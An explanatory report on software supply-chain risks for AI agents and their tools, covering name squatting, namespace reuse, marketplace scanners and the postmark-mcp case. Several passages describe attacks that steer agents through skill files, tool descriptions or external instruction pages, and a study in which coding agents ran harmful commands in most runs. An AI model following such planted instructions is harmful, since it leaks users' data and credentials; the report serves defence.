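Freezing versions and delaying updates work well together. The firm can run the ledger server from a lock file, have the administrator consider updates once a month, and choose only from releases that are at least a week old. Tanaka and colleagues list `uv`, which provides `uvx`, among the package managers with a built-in delay, so the administrator can apply one when generating the new lock file. A month is a compromise, since a server that reads the accounting database probably justifies more frequent reviews if someone has time for them, while a tool that only converts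 dates could update automatically with little risk.

Urgent fixes need to skip the waiting period, and the firm should decide in advance who may allow this. That person should require a published advisory from someone other than the package's publisher, because an attacker who can upload a malicious release can also describe it as an urgent security fix. The administrator should still compare the lock files before installing the fix, which takes minutes when only one package has changed. These steps don't apply to the bank's payments server, because the bank can update it and the firm has no version to pin.

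## What fully qualified names can and cannot identify

The bank's payments server has no version that the firm could pin, but it has a name, as does everything else the agent uses. Even a pin depends on a name, because the launcher can't identify a package from "version 2.1.0" without its name and publisher.

### Two tools called send_invoice

Suppose the firm also lets its agent bill customers. The ledger server offers a tool called `send_invoice`, which emails an invoice to a customer. The firm's tax adviser runs another server with a tool of the same name, which files a copy of an invoice with the tax office. MCP expects a tool's name to be unique within one server, not across every server a host connects to, so neither developer has made a mistake. But the client has to work out which server should receive a call to `send_invoice`, and it can do so in several ways:

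| What the client does | What the model sees | Where the call goes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a prefix for each server | `ledger_send_invoice` and `tax_send_invoice` | To the server whose tool the model picks |
| Keeps the first tool it discovers | One `send_invoice` | To whichever server answered first |
| Lets a later tool replace an earlier one | One `send_invoice` | To whichever server answered last |

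Without prefixes, the same request may reach a different server tomorrow because one server was slow to start. The firm could lose money even without an attacker, because the tax office would receive an invoice that the customer never saw and would not pay.

An attacker can also create the clash on purpose. Bhatt and colleagues describe a malicious document scanner that copies a legitimate one's name, description, input format and provider name, "TrustedSoft Inc." A client that removes apparent duplicates could keep the malicious copy because it discovered that one first.

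Prefixes are the best of these methods, but they identify a server's label rather than the program that runs. Claude Code, for instance, would call the ledger tool `mcp__ledger__send_invoice`, where "ledger" is the label of an entry in the firm's settings. If someone changes the command under that label, the prefix stays the same. Prefixes built from the names that servers report for themselves would be less reliable, since any server can report the name "ledger".

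Skill names collide too. Jia and colleagues found that more than half of the skills in their collection shared a name with another. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill that replaced an agent's built-in skill with a copycat. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026), which summarises research by the company Orca Security, advises marketplaces to warn users about name collisions. Collisions are so common that people would soon ignore a warning about every one, so it would be more useful to warn only when a new skill has the same name as one already on the user's machine.

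### How a publisher proves a name

A fully qualified name includes the publisher or source. In the official MCP Registry, a name starts with the publisher's internet domain, written backwards, followed by a slash and the server's own name. A company that owns the domain `example.com` would publish its ledger server as:

```text
com.example/ledger-server
```

A developer without a domain can use a GitHub account instead, which gives a name such as `io.github.example-user/ledger-server`. The part before the slash is the namespace, and only its owner should be able to add names to it. Since anyone can type `com.example`, the registry requires proof before it accepts an entry:

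1. The publisher creates a private key and a matching public key. It places the public key in the domain's DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain can edit, or in a file on the domain's website.
2. The publisher signs a login request with the private key.
3. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature. If it is valid, the publisher may add entries that begin with `com.example/`.
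4. If an entry points to a package on npm or PyPI, the registry also looks for the server's full name inside that package. This stops a publisher from attaching somebody else's package to its own entry.

For a name based on a GitHub account, signing in to GitHub replaces the first three steps.

Suppose the tax adviser publishes its server as `com.example-tax/filing`. If the client stores each tool with the full name of its server, the two `send_invoice` tools no longer clash. Simple impersonation also fails, because another developer would have to publish a `ledger-server` in a different namespace. The signatures that Bhatt and colleagues propose would stop the fake scanner in much the same way. This helps the clerk only if the approval prompt shows the whole name, because showing just the part after the slash makes the name ambiguous again.

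The proof establishes that somebody controlled a domain or an account when the entry was added, but it gives little evidence of who that was. According to Snyk, a GitHub account one week old was enough to publish on the skill marketplace ClawHub.

Other marketplaces require even less. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares how three of them authenticate publishers. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory rely on a GitHub login, while Skills.sh has no authentication. Skills.sh adds a skill to its index when someone downloads it using the marketplace's command-line tool with usage reporting on. An entry is evidence that someone once downloaded a skill from the listed repository, and the repository's owner may not know the entry exists.

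### Publishers that look familiar

A registry that checks ownership would reject a stranger's claim to `com.example`. It would still accept `com.examp1e`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, from anyone who had bought that domain, because the buyer owns the look-alike name. The Australian guidance calls this squatting, and applies the term to both tools and whole agents published under "legitimate or similar names".

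Attackers have done this on a large scale with repositories. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report from the enterprise security vendor Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Those 800 appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues, but one repository can appear in several, so the number of repositories listed may be lower. The report's figure of 14 million downloads covers the whole operation, most of which had nothing to do with agents.

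In some cases, a user can read a full name correctly and still install a malicious skill. In *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*, Faisal (2026) describes a campaign that AIR Security documented on 26 November 2026. Attackers used 487 GitHub repositories to spread altered copies of popular coding skills. The copies, advertised as improved editions, did what the originals did but also installed a program that stole login details. A full name would have shown that each copy had a different owner from the original, but a developer looking for an improved edition would expect that, because people on GitHub constantly copy and extend one another's work.

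Attackers who steal a publisher's credentials can also distribute malicious code under the correct name. 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper's account of the same campaign, reports that the attackers used developers' stolen credentials to infect more software projects. Anyone who fetched one of those projects would have seen the right publisher, just as users of LiteLLM did when attackers published with its stolen token.

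A copied skill can also be harmless at first. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. A user who examined one of the clones early on could have found nothing wrong with it, and its name would have been the same after the change. Zenity, the company that found the clones, counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of them, but that figure doesn't show how many users were harmed, and Zenity sells protection for agents.

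In each of these cases, nobody checked the publisher against one the firm had already chosen. The firm can fix this by keeping a list of full names taken from the publishers' own documentation or contracts, not from search results, and letting the agent install only components whose names are on it. This would keep out both `com.examp1e` and the improved edition, but not a component released through a listed publisher's stolen account.

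### Names that nobody owned

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. If the name sounds plausible, other people may repeat it, and whoever registers it first decides what code they receive.

Aikido, a security company, traced one such name, `react-codeshift`. It resembles two real tools for rewriting program code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, but no package had that name. Skills that included it in a command had nevertheless spread to 237 repositories. Aikido's researcher registered the name before anyone else did and then saw real attempts to download it. Because the name was in written instructions, agents could keep requesting it long after the model that generated it was out of use.

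A fully qualified name offers little protection when a model invents it. Installation fails safely while the name is unregistered, but once somebody registers it, the name points to a real entry with a real owner. A model can invent a publisher as easily as a package. If it writes `io.github.ledger-tools/server` and nobody has the GitHub account `ledger-tools`, a stranger can create that account and pass the registry's ownership check.

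Some people appear to be preparing to exploit this kind of mistake, or others like it. The Next Web reports that Zenity found hundreds of package names that somebody had reserved and left empty, which Zenity took to be preparation for later attacks. An empty package contains nothing for a scanner to flag, so even if a name has been in a registry for months, that is poor evidence that it is the one the skill's author intended.

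Web addresses have the same weakness. Programmers often make up placeholder domains when they write examples. A few domains, including `example.com`, are permanently reserved for this, but people use others that anyone can buy. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found such domains in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills. The domains had begun to redirect visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked so that only some visitors received them, and Manifold observed them on Apple computers. A reviewer who opened the address on a different machine might well have seen a harmless page.

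Neither figure measures how many agents visited the addresses. A placeholder address in a sample file may never receive a request, but an agent that follows a skill's instructions literally could send data to it.

In both cases, nobody checked whether the name led to the intended component when the author wrote it down. Skill authors can test every command and address before they publish. A firm that uses the skills can't rely on authors having done this, but it can have the package manager refuse any name that isn't on the firm's approved list. The agent then gets an error when it requests `react-codeshift`, regardless of who owns that name.

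### The right name under a new owner

A name may also belong to someone else by the time the agent uses it, even if it was correct when the firm approved it. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and services, studied how this happens on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models under names of the form `Author/ModelName` (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). No two authors can have the same name at one time, but when an author deletes an account, anyone can register its name and upload a model under the old model's name.

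Their example is an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model that finds cavities in dental images. What its users notice depends on how the company leaves the platform:

| | DentalAI deletes its account | DentalAI transfers the model to a buyer, then deletes its account |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone takes the name | Requests for the model fail | Hugging Face redirects requests to the buyer's copy |
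| What users notice | An error | Nothing |
| After a stranger takes the name | Requests succeed again, with the stranger's model | The redirect stops, and requests receive the stranger's model |

The transfer is more dangerous than the deletion. A deletion causes an error, which gives users a reason to look for a replacement. But after a transfer, their programs keep working until the stranger takes over the name, and may appear to work even then.

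Saraf and Balassiano looked for reusable names on AI platforms and in open-source projects. They went through the Hugging Face models that Google offered for direct deployment on Vertex AI, its service for companies to run models, and checked whether each author still existed. Several did not, although Google still marked their models as verified. They registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to them. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. They got the same result with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and removed their code from both models afterwards. They also found several models with reusable names on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science.

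They then searched GitHub for projects whose code fetches models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names, and checked whether each author's name was available to register. They report "thousands" of susceptible projects without giving an exact total or the number of projects searched, so the figure shows that the problem is widespread but can't be turned into a rate. It counts projects that someone could have attacked, whether or not anyone did.

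Google's verification mark confirmed that a model could run on Vertex AI, which remained true after the author left. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment. This fixes most of the problem, but a scan that checks only whether the author exists would still miss a name that a stranger had taken since the previous scan.

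Skills have the same problem because many marketplaces store only a pointer to a GitHub repository. When a user renames their account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. Someone else can then take the old account name and create a repository with the old repository's name, unless the original had enough downloads for GitHub to retire the name permanently.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested this by registering the abandoned account names and entering the old repository names to see whether GitHub would allow them. They did not create the repositories, so the existing redirects kept working. They still hold the account names to keep attackers from using them. They found 121 skills that pointed to seven repositories an attacker could have recreated. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44.

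That is about one in a thousand of the skills the two marketplaces listed. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and tested only repositories with at least five GitHub stars. Most of the skills they found had few users. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032.

AIR Security gives much larger numbers. In a demonstration it calls SkillJacking, AIR took over repositories behind 925 skills that people were already using, and says this affected 134,000 agents. Its summary doesn't explain how it identified the skills or counted the agents, so it's unclear whether those agents had a skill installed, had downloaded one once, or fetched one after the takeover. The average of about 145 agents per skill doesn't necessarily conflict with a median of 25 downloads, since a few popular skills can raise an average a great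 deal. But the smaller count from Holzbauer and colleagues is better evidence that the weakness exists, because they describe their test in enough detail for others to repeat it, and AIR has a commercial interest here. It is still uncertain how many agents the weakness could reach.

For both the models and the skills, nothing checked that the name still belonged to the approved owner. Platforms can fix this by never reissuing a name or by distributing their own copies. ClawHub already distributes skills directly, and Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the other two marketplaces do the same. The firm can protect itself by keeping a private copy or by pinning the commit it reviewed, which a stranger's new repository would not contain.

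Names based on internet domains can also pass to a new owner. If the owner of `example.com` forgets to renew it, whoever buys it can put a new key in its DNS records and prove control of `com.example`. The registry would be right to accept the proof. A firm could notice the new key if it had recorded the old one along with the name, but a new key wouldn't prove that the owner had changed, because honest publishers also replace their keys from time to time.

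### The model chooses before the client looks up a name

All these checks start from a name, but the model responds to a request by choosing a tool from its description, before the client looks up any name. If the model picks the wrong tool, the client will still resolve that tool's name correctly, so the checks will not catch the mistake.

When the host defers loading tools, descriptions can also affect which ones the model's search returns. A publisher can therefore improve a tool's chances in both the search and the final choice by wording its description to match common requests. The full registry name usually affects neither. The model may see a prefix such as "ledger", but it won't necessarily give the prefix more weight than a sentence that calls a rival tool "official" or "the most accurate". Bhatt and colleagues note that a tool's description can include such claims without any support.

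The Australian guidance gives no figure for how much a persuasive description improves a tool's chances of being chosen. The effect probably varies between models and tasks, so a firm with something at stake would do better to measure it on its own agent. It could set up two harmless tools with identical code, one described plainly and the other boastfully, and send the agent 100 ordinary requests. It should randomise the order of the tools, in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first, and swap their names halfway through. If the wording made no difference, each tool would get between about 40 and 60 of the calls in 95% of such trials. A split of 80 to 20 would show that the wording was influencing the agent's choices.

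Even when the model picks the right tool, another tool's description can change how the model uses it, as in Invariant Labs' experiment with redirected email. CrowdStrike, another security vendor, calls this tool shadowing in *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026). A fully qualified name doesn't prevent it, because the agent is already calling the reviewed tool by its correct name. CrowdStrike recommends checking a call's inputs against permitted values before the tool runs. For an email tool, that could mean a list of allowed recipients.

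Where a mistake would be expensive, the firm can take the choice of tool away from the model. If the agent has only one tool that can check a supplier, a rival tool's description cannot influence the choice. The host can also require, in ordinary code, that every supplier check goes to the partner agent named in the contract. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but a firm rarely wants its agent to choose who provides a credit check.

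A full name is still worth recording because it identifies the publisher of an entry better than a label or description can. It doesn't identify the bytes that will run or show whether they are safe. The IT administrator's record for the ledger server therefore needs separate fields for the name `com.example/ledger-server`, the digests of the files, and what the reviewer found in them. If the last field is blank, the firm knows which publisher it is trusting but has not reviewed the server.

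## What registry review can and cannot catch

The IT administrator might leave the review field blank because a registry has already checked the server. Whether that is reasonable depends on which of these jobs the registry does:

- establish who published an entry
- scan it with software before listing it
- have a person review it
- keep published versions unchanged
- remove harmful entries
- warn people who already have a copy

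A registry can do the first job well and skip the second, and the word "verified" on a listing may refer to any of these jobs.

### Three registries compared

The official MCP Registry mainly checks that a publisher controls the domain or account in a server's name. In their overview of the registry, its maintainers leave scanning server code to "the broader ecosystem". Under the registry's *Moderation Policy*, they remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and don't guarantee any moderation.

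According to the MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody can change a version's metadata after publication, and publishers cannot currently delete their servers. These rules protect only the server's description, because the package itself is on npm, PyPI or a similar service. Anyone who finds a malicious server has to report it to both that service and the MCP Registry. If only the MCP Registry acts, a launcher can still fetch the package by name.

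Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, does more of the review work itself. According to Docker (2025), it ties each local server it builds to one commit, and an entry without a commit fails an automatic check. Every night, a program checks the publishers' repositories for newer commits and proposes an update for each server that has changed. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read the changes and write a report. A critical finding blocks the update, and a person makes the final decision. One sample report covers 23 commits to a toolkit from the payments company Stripe, which is a lot for a person to read without help.

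The code under review may contain text meant to mislead an AI reviewer, so Docker runs its reviewers without internet access, passwords or permission to change the code. These restrictions limit the damage a misled reviewer can do, but it could still write a favourable report, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process. Docker hopes eventually to approve most updates automatically. By December 2025 its reviews had found security-related mistakes but nothing malicious, so these results don't show how well the process would detect an attack.

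ClawHub, the public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, has far more entries and relies on software to check them. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of listed skills rose from 33,399 in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. It also reports that 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little sign that other users had examined them.

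| Job | MCP Registry | Docker's catalogue | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the publisher | Checks control of a domain or account | Marks known publishers and community servers | Requires a GitHub login |
| Scan | Leaves it to others | AI review of new local servers and updates | Several automated scanners |
| Review by hand | Not promised | A person decides on each update | Not required for publication in early 2026 |
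| Keep versions unchanged | Metadata only | Source code, by commit | Lists versions and the digests of their files |
| Remove entries | By hand, after a report | Can withdraw the images it builds | Can flag a skill or make it harder to find |
| Warn existing users | Explains only how to report a server | Describes no such warning | Shows scan results on the skill's page |

All three are weakest in the last row. A warning on a web page reaches someone about to install a skill, but not the clerk who installed it in March and has no reason to visit the page again.

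### Two tests of marketplaces

OX Security, which sells software-security tools, submitted a malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces. Its paper *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine accepted the server without review and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The summary gives no outcome for the remaining marketplace. This is good evidence that most of these marketplaces did not check new entries, but weaker evidence that GitHub's registry is safe, because blocking one server doesn't show how often it would catch better-disguised ones.

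AIR Security tested marketplaces that do scan, using a harmless skill that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a skill marketplace's repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill gained credibility by inheriting the repository's star count. An Instagram advertisement attracted users (The Hacker News, 2026).

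Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by Skills.sh, rated the skill safe. They examined only the files in the package, which directed the agent to setup instructions on an outside web page. At first the page led to genuine documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page, and agents that followed the new instructions ran a script that sent AIR the user's email address. AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way.

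The skill kept the same owner throughout, unlike the one in AIR's SkillJacking demonstration. Its files still matched the reviewed copy, but nothing checked the page when an agent fetched it. A publisher can fix this by including the instructions in the package, where a scanner can read the same text that the agent will follow. Anthropic's software directory policy similarly bans skills that direct Claude to fetch instructions for its behaviour from external sources.

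Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the 26,000 figure, and the company was launching its own marketplace. There is better evidence that the scanners are weak. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until a scanner accepts it.

### Why counts of malicious skills differ

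In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub in a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. Some skills displayed fake error messages to trick users into running commands that installed password-stealing software. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* reports that ClawHub did not scan submissions for malicious instructions at the time.

Reports of the campaign's size vary widely. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a first audit by the security company Koi, which found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. A larger scan by Bitdefender found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count of at least 1,184 from the security group Antiy CERT, which linked them to twelve accounts. The largest account published 354 of the skills according to *ASTELD*, but 677 according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

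The researchers counted at different times, and they did not all count the same thing. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 skills that its researchers had confirmed by hand, and counts a republished copy as a separate skill. Copies can make a large difference to the total. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills from public registries, and only 193 remained. They checked those by hand and judged 148 to be clearly malicious.

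The total number of malicious listings helps estimate how likely a user was to come across one, but the smaller number is better for judging how many different attacks a scanner must recognise. Because the listings came from a small number of accounts, ClawHub could also have slowed the campaign by limiting how many skills a new account could publish. This would not have required anyone to read the skills, although the attackers could have opened more accounts.

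### How often scanners are right

A scanner can miss a malicious skill or flag a harmless one. Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some scanners use fixed rules, some add a language model, and others give the whole job to an agent. The table compares some of their results with those of two smaller projects that each also built a scanner, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) and *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

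| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with the model Qwen3.6 | Yang, Ying and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's scanner, with Qwen3.6 | Yang, Ying and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| ClawHub's own rules | Yang, Ying and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's scanner, default settings | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco's scanner, with Qwen3 8B | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% |
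| Cisco's scanner, with GPT-5.4-mini | Yang, Fu and colleagues | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| SkillGate | Yang, Fu and colleagues | 76.9% | 1.1% |

The four sets of results for Cisco's scanner differ widely because the researchers used different skills, models and warning thresholds. Yang, Fu and colleagues counted only findings that the scanner rated critical, which prevented false alarms but also discarded most of the correct findings. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate and the threshold used for both.

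None of the surveyed marketplaces used skill-vetter, the best scanner overall in the six-way comparison. SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, had no scanner.

Even 93% detection with 6.3% false alarms creates a lot of work if malicious skills are rare. Let *q* be the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags. The share of warnings that are correct is:

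`r × q / (r × q + f × (1 − q))`

If 1% of 65,000 skills were malicious, the best scanner would catch about 605 of the 650 and miss 45. It would also flag about 4,050 harmless skills, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. At ten minutes each, checking all the warnings would take one person about 19 weeks of full-time work. New skills would arrive in the meantime. More than 26,000 of the skills on ClawHub in June dated from March, or about 850 for each day of that month.

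Yang, Ying and colleagues estimated that scanning all 65,000 skills using skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would cost about $75, or about a tenth of a cent per skill. With GPT-5.4, it would cost about $33,000 and flag 31% of the harmless skills.

The scanners' owners report better results. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports an F1 score above 0.98 for AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner used by ClawHub, when it runs with the strongest models. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the same team also built the test. In the six-way comparison, the scanner scored at most 0.898, though with different models. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. Its three simple text classifiers scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on a random sample of skills, but only about 0.65 on skills from sources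 absent from the training data. On skills from these new sources, the best classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

### Why scanners miss skills or disagree

Many false alarms come from skills that need sensitive access to do their job. In the six-way comparison, access to credentials or local data accounted for 36% of the findings behind false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill because the skill sent an access key to the service that issued it, which is how logging in normally works. The firm's invoice plug-in could trigger similar warnings because it reads financial documents and works alongside a tool that prepares payments.

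Scanners that rely on fixed rules often miss malicious instructions written in ordinary language. On one set of skills containing such instructions, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added. In 475 of their 589 misses, the two agent-based scanners recorded the suspicious behaviour but classified it as harmless or out of scope. Reviewers who read only the final verdict would not see this evidence, so a registry should also show them the dismissed findings.

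Running a skill in an isolated environment can provide better evidence. When Truong-Le and colleagues combined this with static checks and a language model, they caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. They caution that a single run doesn't cover everything a skill might do. Running AIR's skill before AIR changed the web page also wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Using several scanners doesn't settle whether a skill is safe either, because scanners often disagree. Xiong and Zhang studied 61,990 skills that three ClawHub scanners had all checked. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Holzbauer and colleagues also found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh.

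To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scan results. The three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures don't measure malware alone, because the reviewers also flagged skills with privacy or financial concerns. The 180 skills came from a small group whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the figures may not hold for the rest of ClawHub.

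### What agents do with a malicious skill

Agents rarely recognise a malicious skill that a registry has let through. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started with 471 commands from a library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. The researchers then put one file at a time in a project and asked a coding agent to build a simple web app there.

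Across 5,629 completed runs, Google's Gemini CLI ran the harmful command, or said it would, in about 96% of cases. Alibaba's Qwen Code did so in 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of all runs, or about 112. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without committing to run it.

The researchers switched on automatic approval, so nobody could refuse a command. They call their rates a lower bound because more elaborate attacks might work better. But the rates could be too high for a firm whose staff approve each command. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, and newer models may resist attacks better. The study doesn't measure how many of the files a registry would have accepted. It does show that a firm using these agents unattended can't count on them to correct a registry's mistakes.

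### How postmark-mcp turned harmful

A registry can review a package correctly on the day it arrives and still distribute malware later. On 15 September 2025, a developer uploaded an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` to npm, according to The Hacker News (2025). It was a working copy of a genuine server from the email company Postmark. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. One line added in that version sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address.

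Koi discovered the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version's behaviour. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package. It had 1,643 downloads in total, which may include repeat downloads by the same users and downloads of versions without the harmful line.

By the dates above, this package's 15 clean versions spanned only two days, which is hardly a track record. Postmark says the developer "built trust over 15 versions", and Bishop Fox uses the case to warn, correctly, that a clean history doesn't guarantee a clean future. A user who saw only the version number might have taken the package for a mature product, so a registry could help by displaying the package's age beside its version.

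Nobody checked whether the publisher was the real company, which had never published its server on npm. That check would have kept the package out from the start. Nobody reviewed version 1.0.16 before users received it, either. A process like Docker's would have shown a reviewer the one added line, which is much easier to judge than a whole server.

Waiting a week before updating might not have been enough. The week would have ended on 24 September, two days before the date of OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages.

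### What curation adds and what it costs

A curated registry lists only components that somebody has chosen and checked. With fewer entries, people have time to read them, which nobody could do with 850 new skills a day. Harmful components can also be removed faster. Docker, for example, can withdraw the image of a server it builds without waiting for npm or the publisher. Anthropic requires developers in its directory to provide verified contact details, so there is someone to ask when a component causes problems.

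The advantages of curation shrink as the list grows, unless the registry hires more reviewers or accepts more of its scanners' verdicts without human review. Curation also makes each mistake more serious, because users who trust the registry are likely to check less for themselves. AIR's skill benefited from this trust when the maintainers of a popular repository accepted it. Even careful curation can fail on the user's machine. In Plugin4Shell, coding agents did not verify the commits that marketplaces had pinned.

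Anyone who relies on a single registry also depends on it for evidence. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped displaying users' comments. The researchers could continue because they had saved copies. An investigator who started later might not have been able to find out what a skill contained in March.

Removing a package from a registry also does not remove copies that people have already installed. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* notes that organisations using `postmark-mcp` remained affected after its deletion. They had to remove it themselves and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email. A firm that keeps a list of its installed versions can automatically check the list against a public vulnerability database every day. The OSV entry for `postmark-mcp`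 makes this easy because it lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

### Why an allow list needs exact versions

A firm can curate for itself by keeping a private allow list, as government agencies recommend. Chi argues in *Every 10th MCP server is one person* that few companies would review a thousand servers, but that they would review the twenty they use. Chi's employer, Archestra, sells a product based on this idea. The title's figure of one in ten is less convincing, since it appears to describe the lowest-scoring tenth of Archestra's catalogue and doesn't show how many of the other servers also depend on one person. The argument for a short list doesn't depend on that figure, and the invoice agent has only five components.

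What the list achieves depends on what its entries specify. Suppose that the firm had approved `postmark-mcp` on 16 September 2025, before the harmful release:

| Entry on the allow list | What the firm could have run a day later |
|---|---|
| The package name | The harmful version |
| The name and the approved version | The approved version, possibly with new dependencies |
| The name, version and a lock file with digests | The approved version with the same dependencies |

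If the firm had listed only a name, it would have approved every future release in advance, and its review would have had the same weakness as a registry's review at entry. Listing an exact version doesn't make up for failing to check the publisher, because the approved version would still have been an impostor's copy.

A private registry can have the same problem if it copies a public one automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* encourages companies to build private registries on the public registry's data, which it describes as "self-reported" by the servers' maintainers. If a private registry adds each new version as it appears, the company has not reviewed what its own registry lists. New versions should wait until somebody approves them.

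An allow list with exact versions takes more work, and staff may bypass it if approval is slow. Bishop Fox recommends giving them a way to request a server that isn't on the list, because otherwise they may run it somewhere the firm can't see. If the accounts clerk needs a currency converter on Monday and hears nothing until the end of the month, the clerk will probably use an unreviewed one.

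## Remote servers, hosted models and other agents

An allow list can record an exact version of the ledger server, but only a name and an address for the bank's payments server, the hosted model and the partner agent. These three run on other organisations' computers, so the firm has no files to pin. It can learn about them only from what its client can observe from outside and what their operators disclose.

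### What a client can observe about a remote server

When the invoice agent connects to the payments server, its client can observe four things:

| What the client observes | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The address | Where the client sends its requests | Which program answers there |
| The certificate | That the server holds a private key for the bank's domain | Which code uses that key |
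| The tool definitions | The text the server sent this time | Whether the code does what the text describes |
| The replies | What the server returned for these inputs | What else it did with them |

Suppose the bank replaces its payments software overnight. The new version loads 40 different libraries and sends every payee's name to an outside fraud-screening company. Afterward, the client still sees the same address, a valid certificate, the same definitions and the usual reply that the transfer is ready. Recording the certificate wouldn't reveal the change, because operators renew certificates every few months whether or not their software has changed. The extra screening may well be an improvement, but the finance manager can't detect it from the connection.

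Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, contrasts remote servers with local ones, whose users can read the code and pin a version. Totten's company, Zuplo, sells a gateway that sits between agents and remote servers, though Totten acknowledges that it did not yet block changed definitions automatically. The comparison overstates the stability of local servers, since only one whose code is frozen stays the same until its user changes it. It also omits that the operator of a remote server, such as a bank, can repair a flaw for all its customers within an hour.

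### Model names that stay fixed and names that move

The IT administrator approved the hosted model by entering its name in the settings. Some model names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different model later. It is hard to tell them apart by looking:

| Name in the settings | What it refers to | What can change |
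|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One snapshot | The systems around the model |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest dated snapshot of that version | The snapshot |
| `chat-latest` | The latest model available in ChatGPT | The model |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | One stable model | Usually nothing, according to Google |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | The newest release of that type | The model |

The first two names differ by one digit, but only the first is a fixed identifier. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that names without a date became fixed identifiers with the 4.6 generation. For earlier models, the fixed identifier includes a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter name is an alias.

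OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four releases of `chat-latest` between 5 May and 6 August 2026, each time recommending a different model for production use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers its most capable model, describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version but lists only `gpt-6-astra`, so customers can't choose a dated version.

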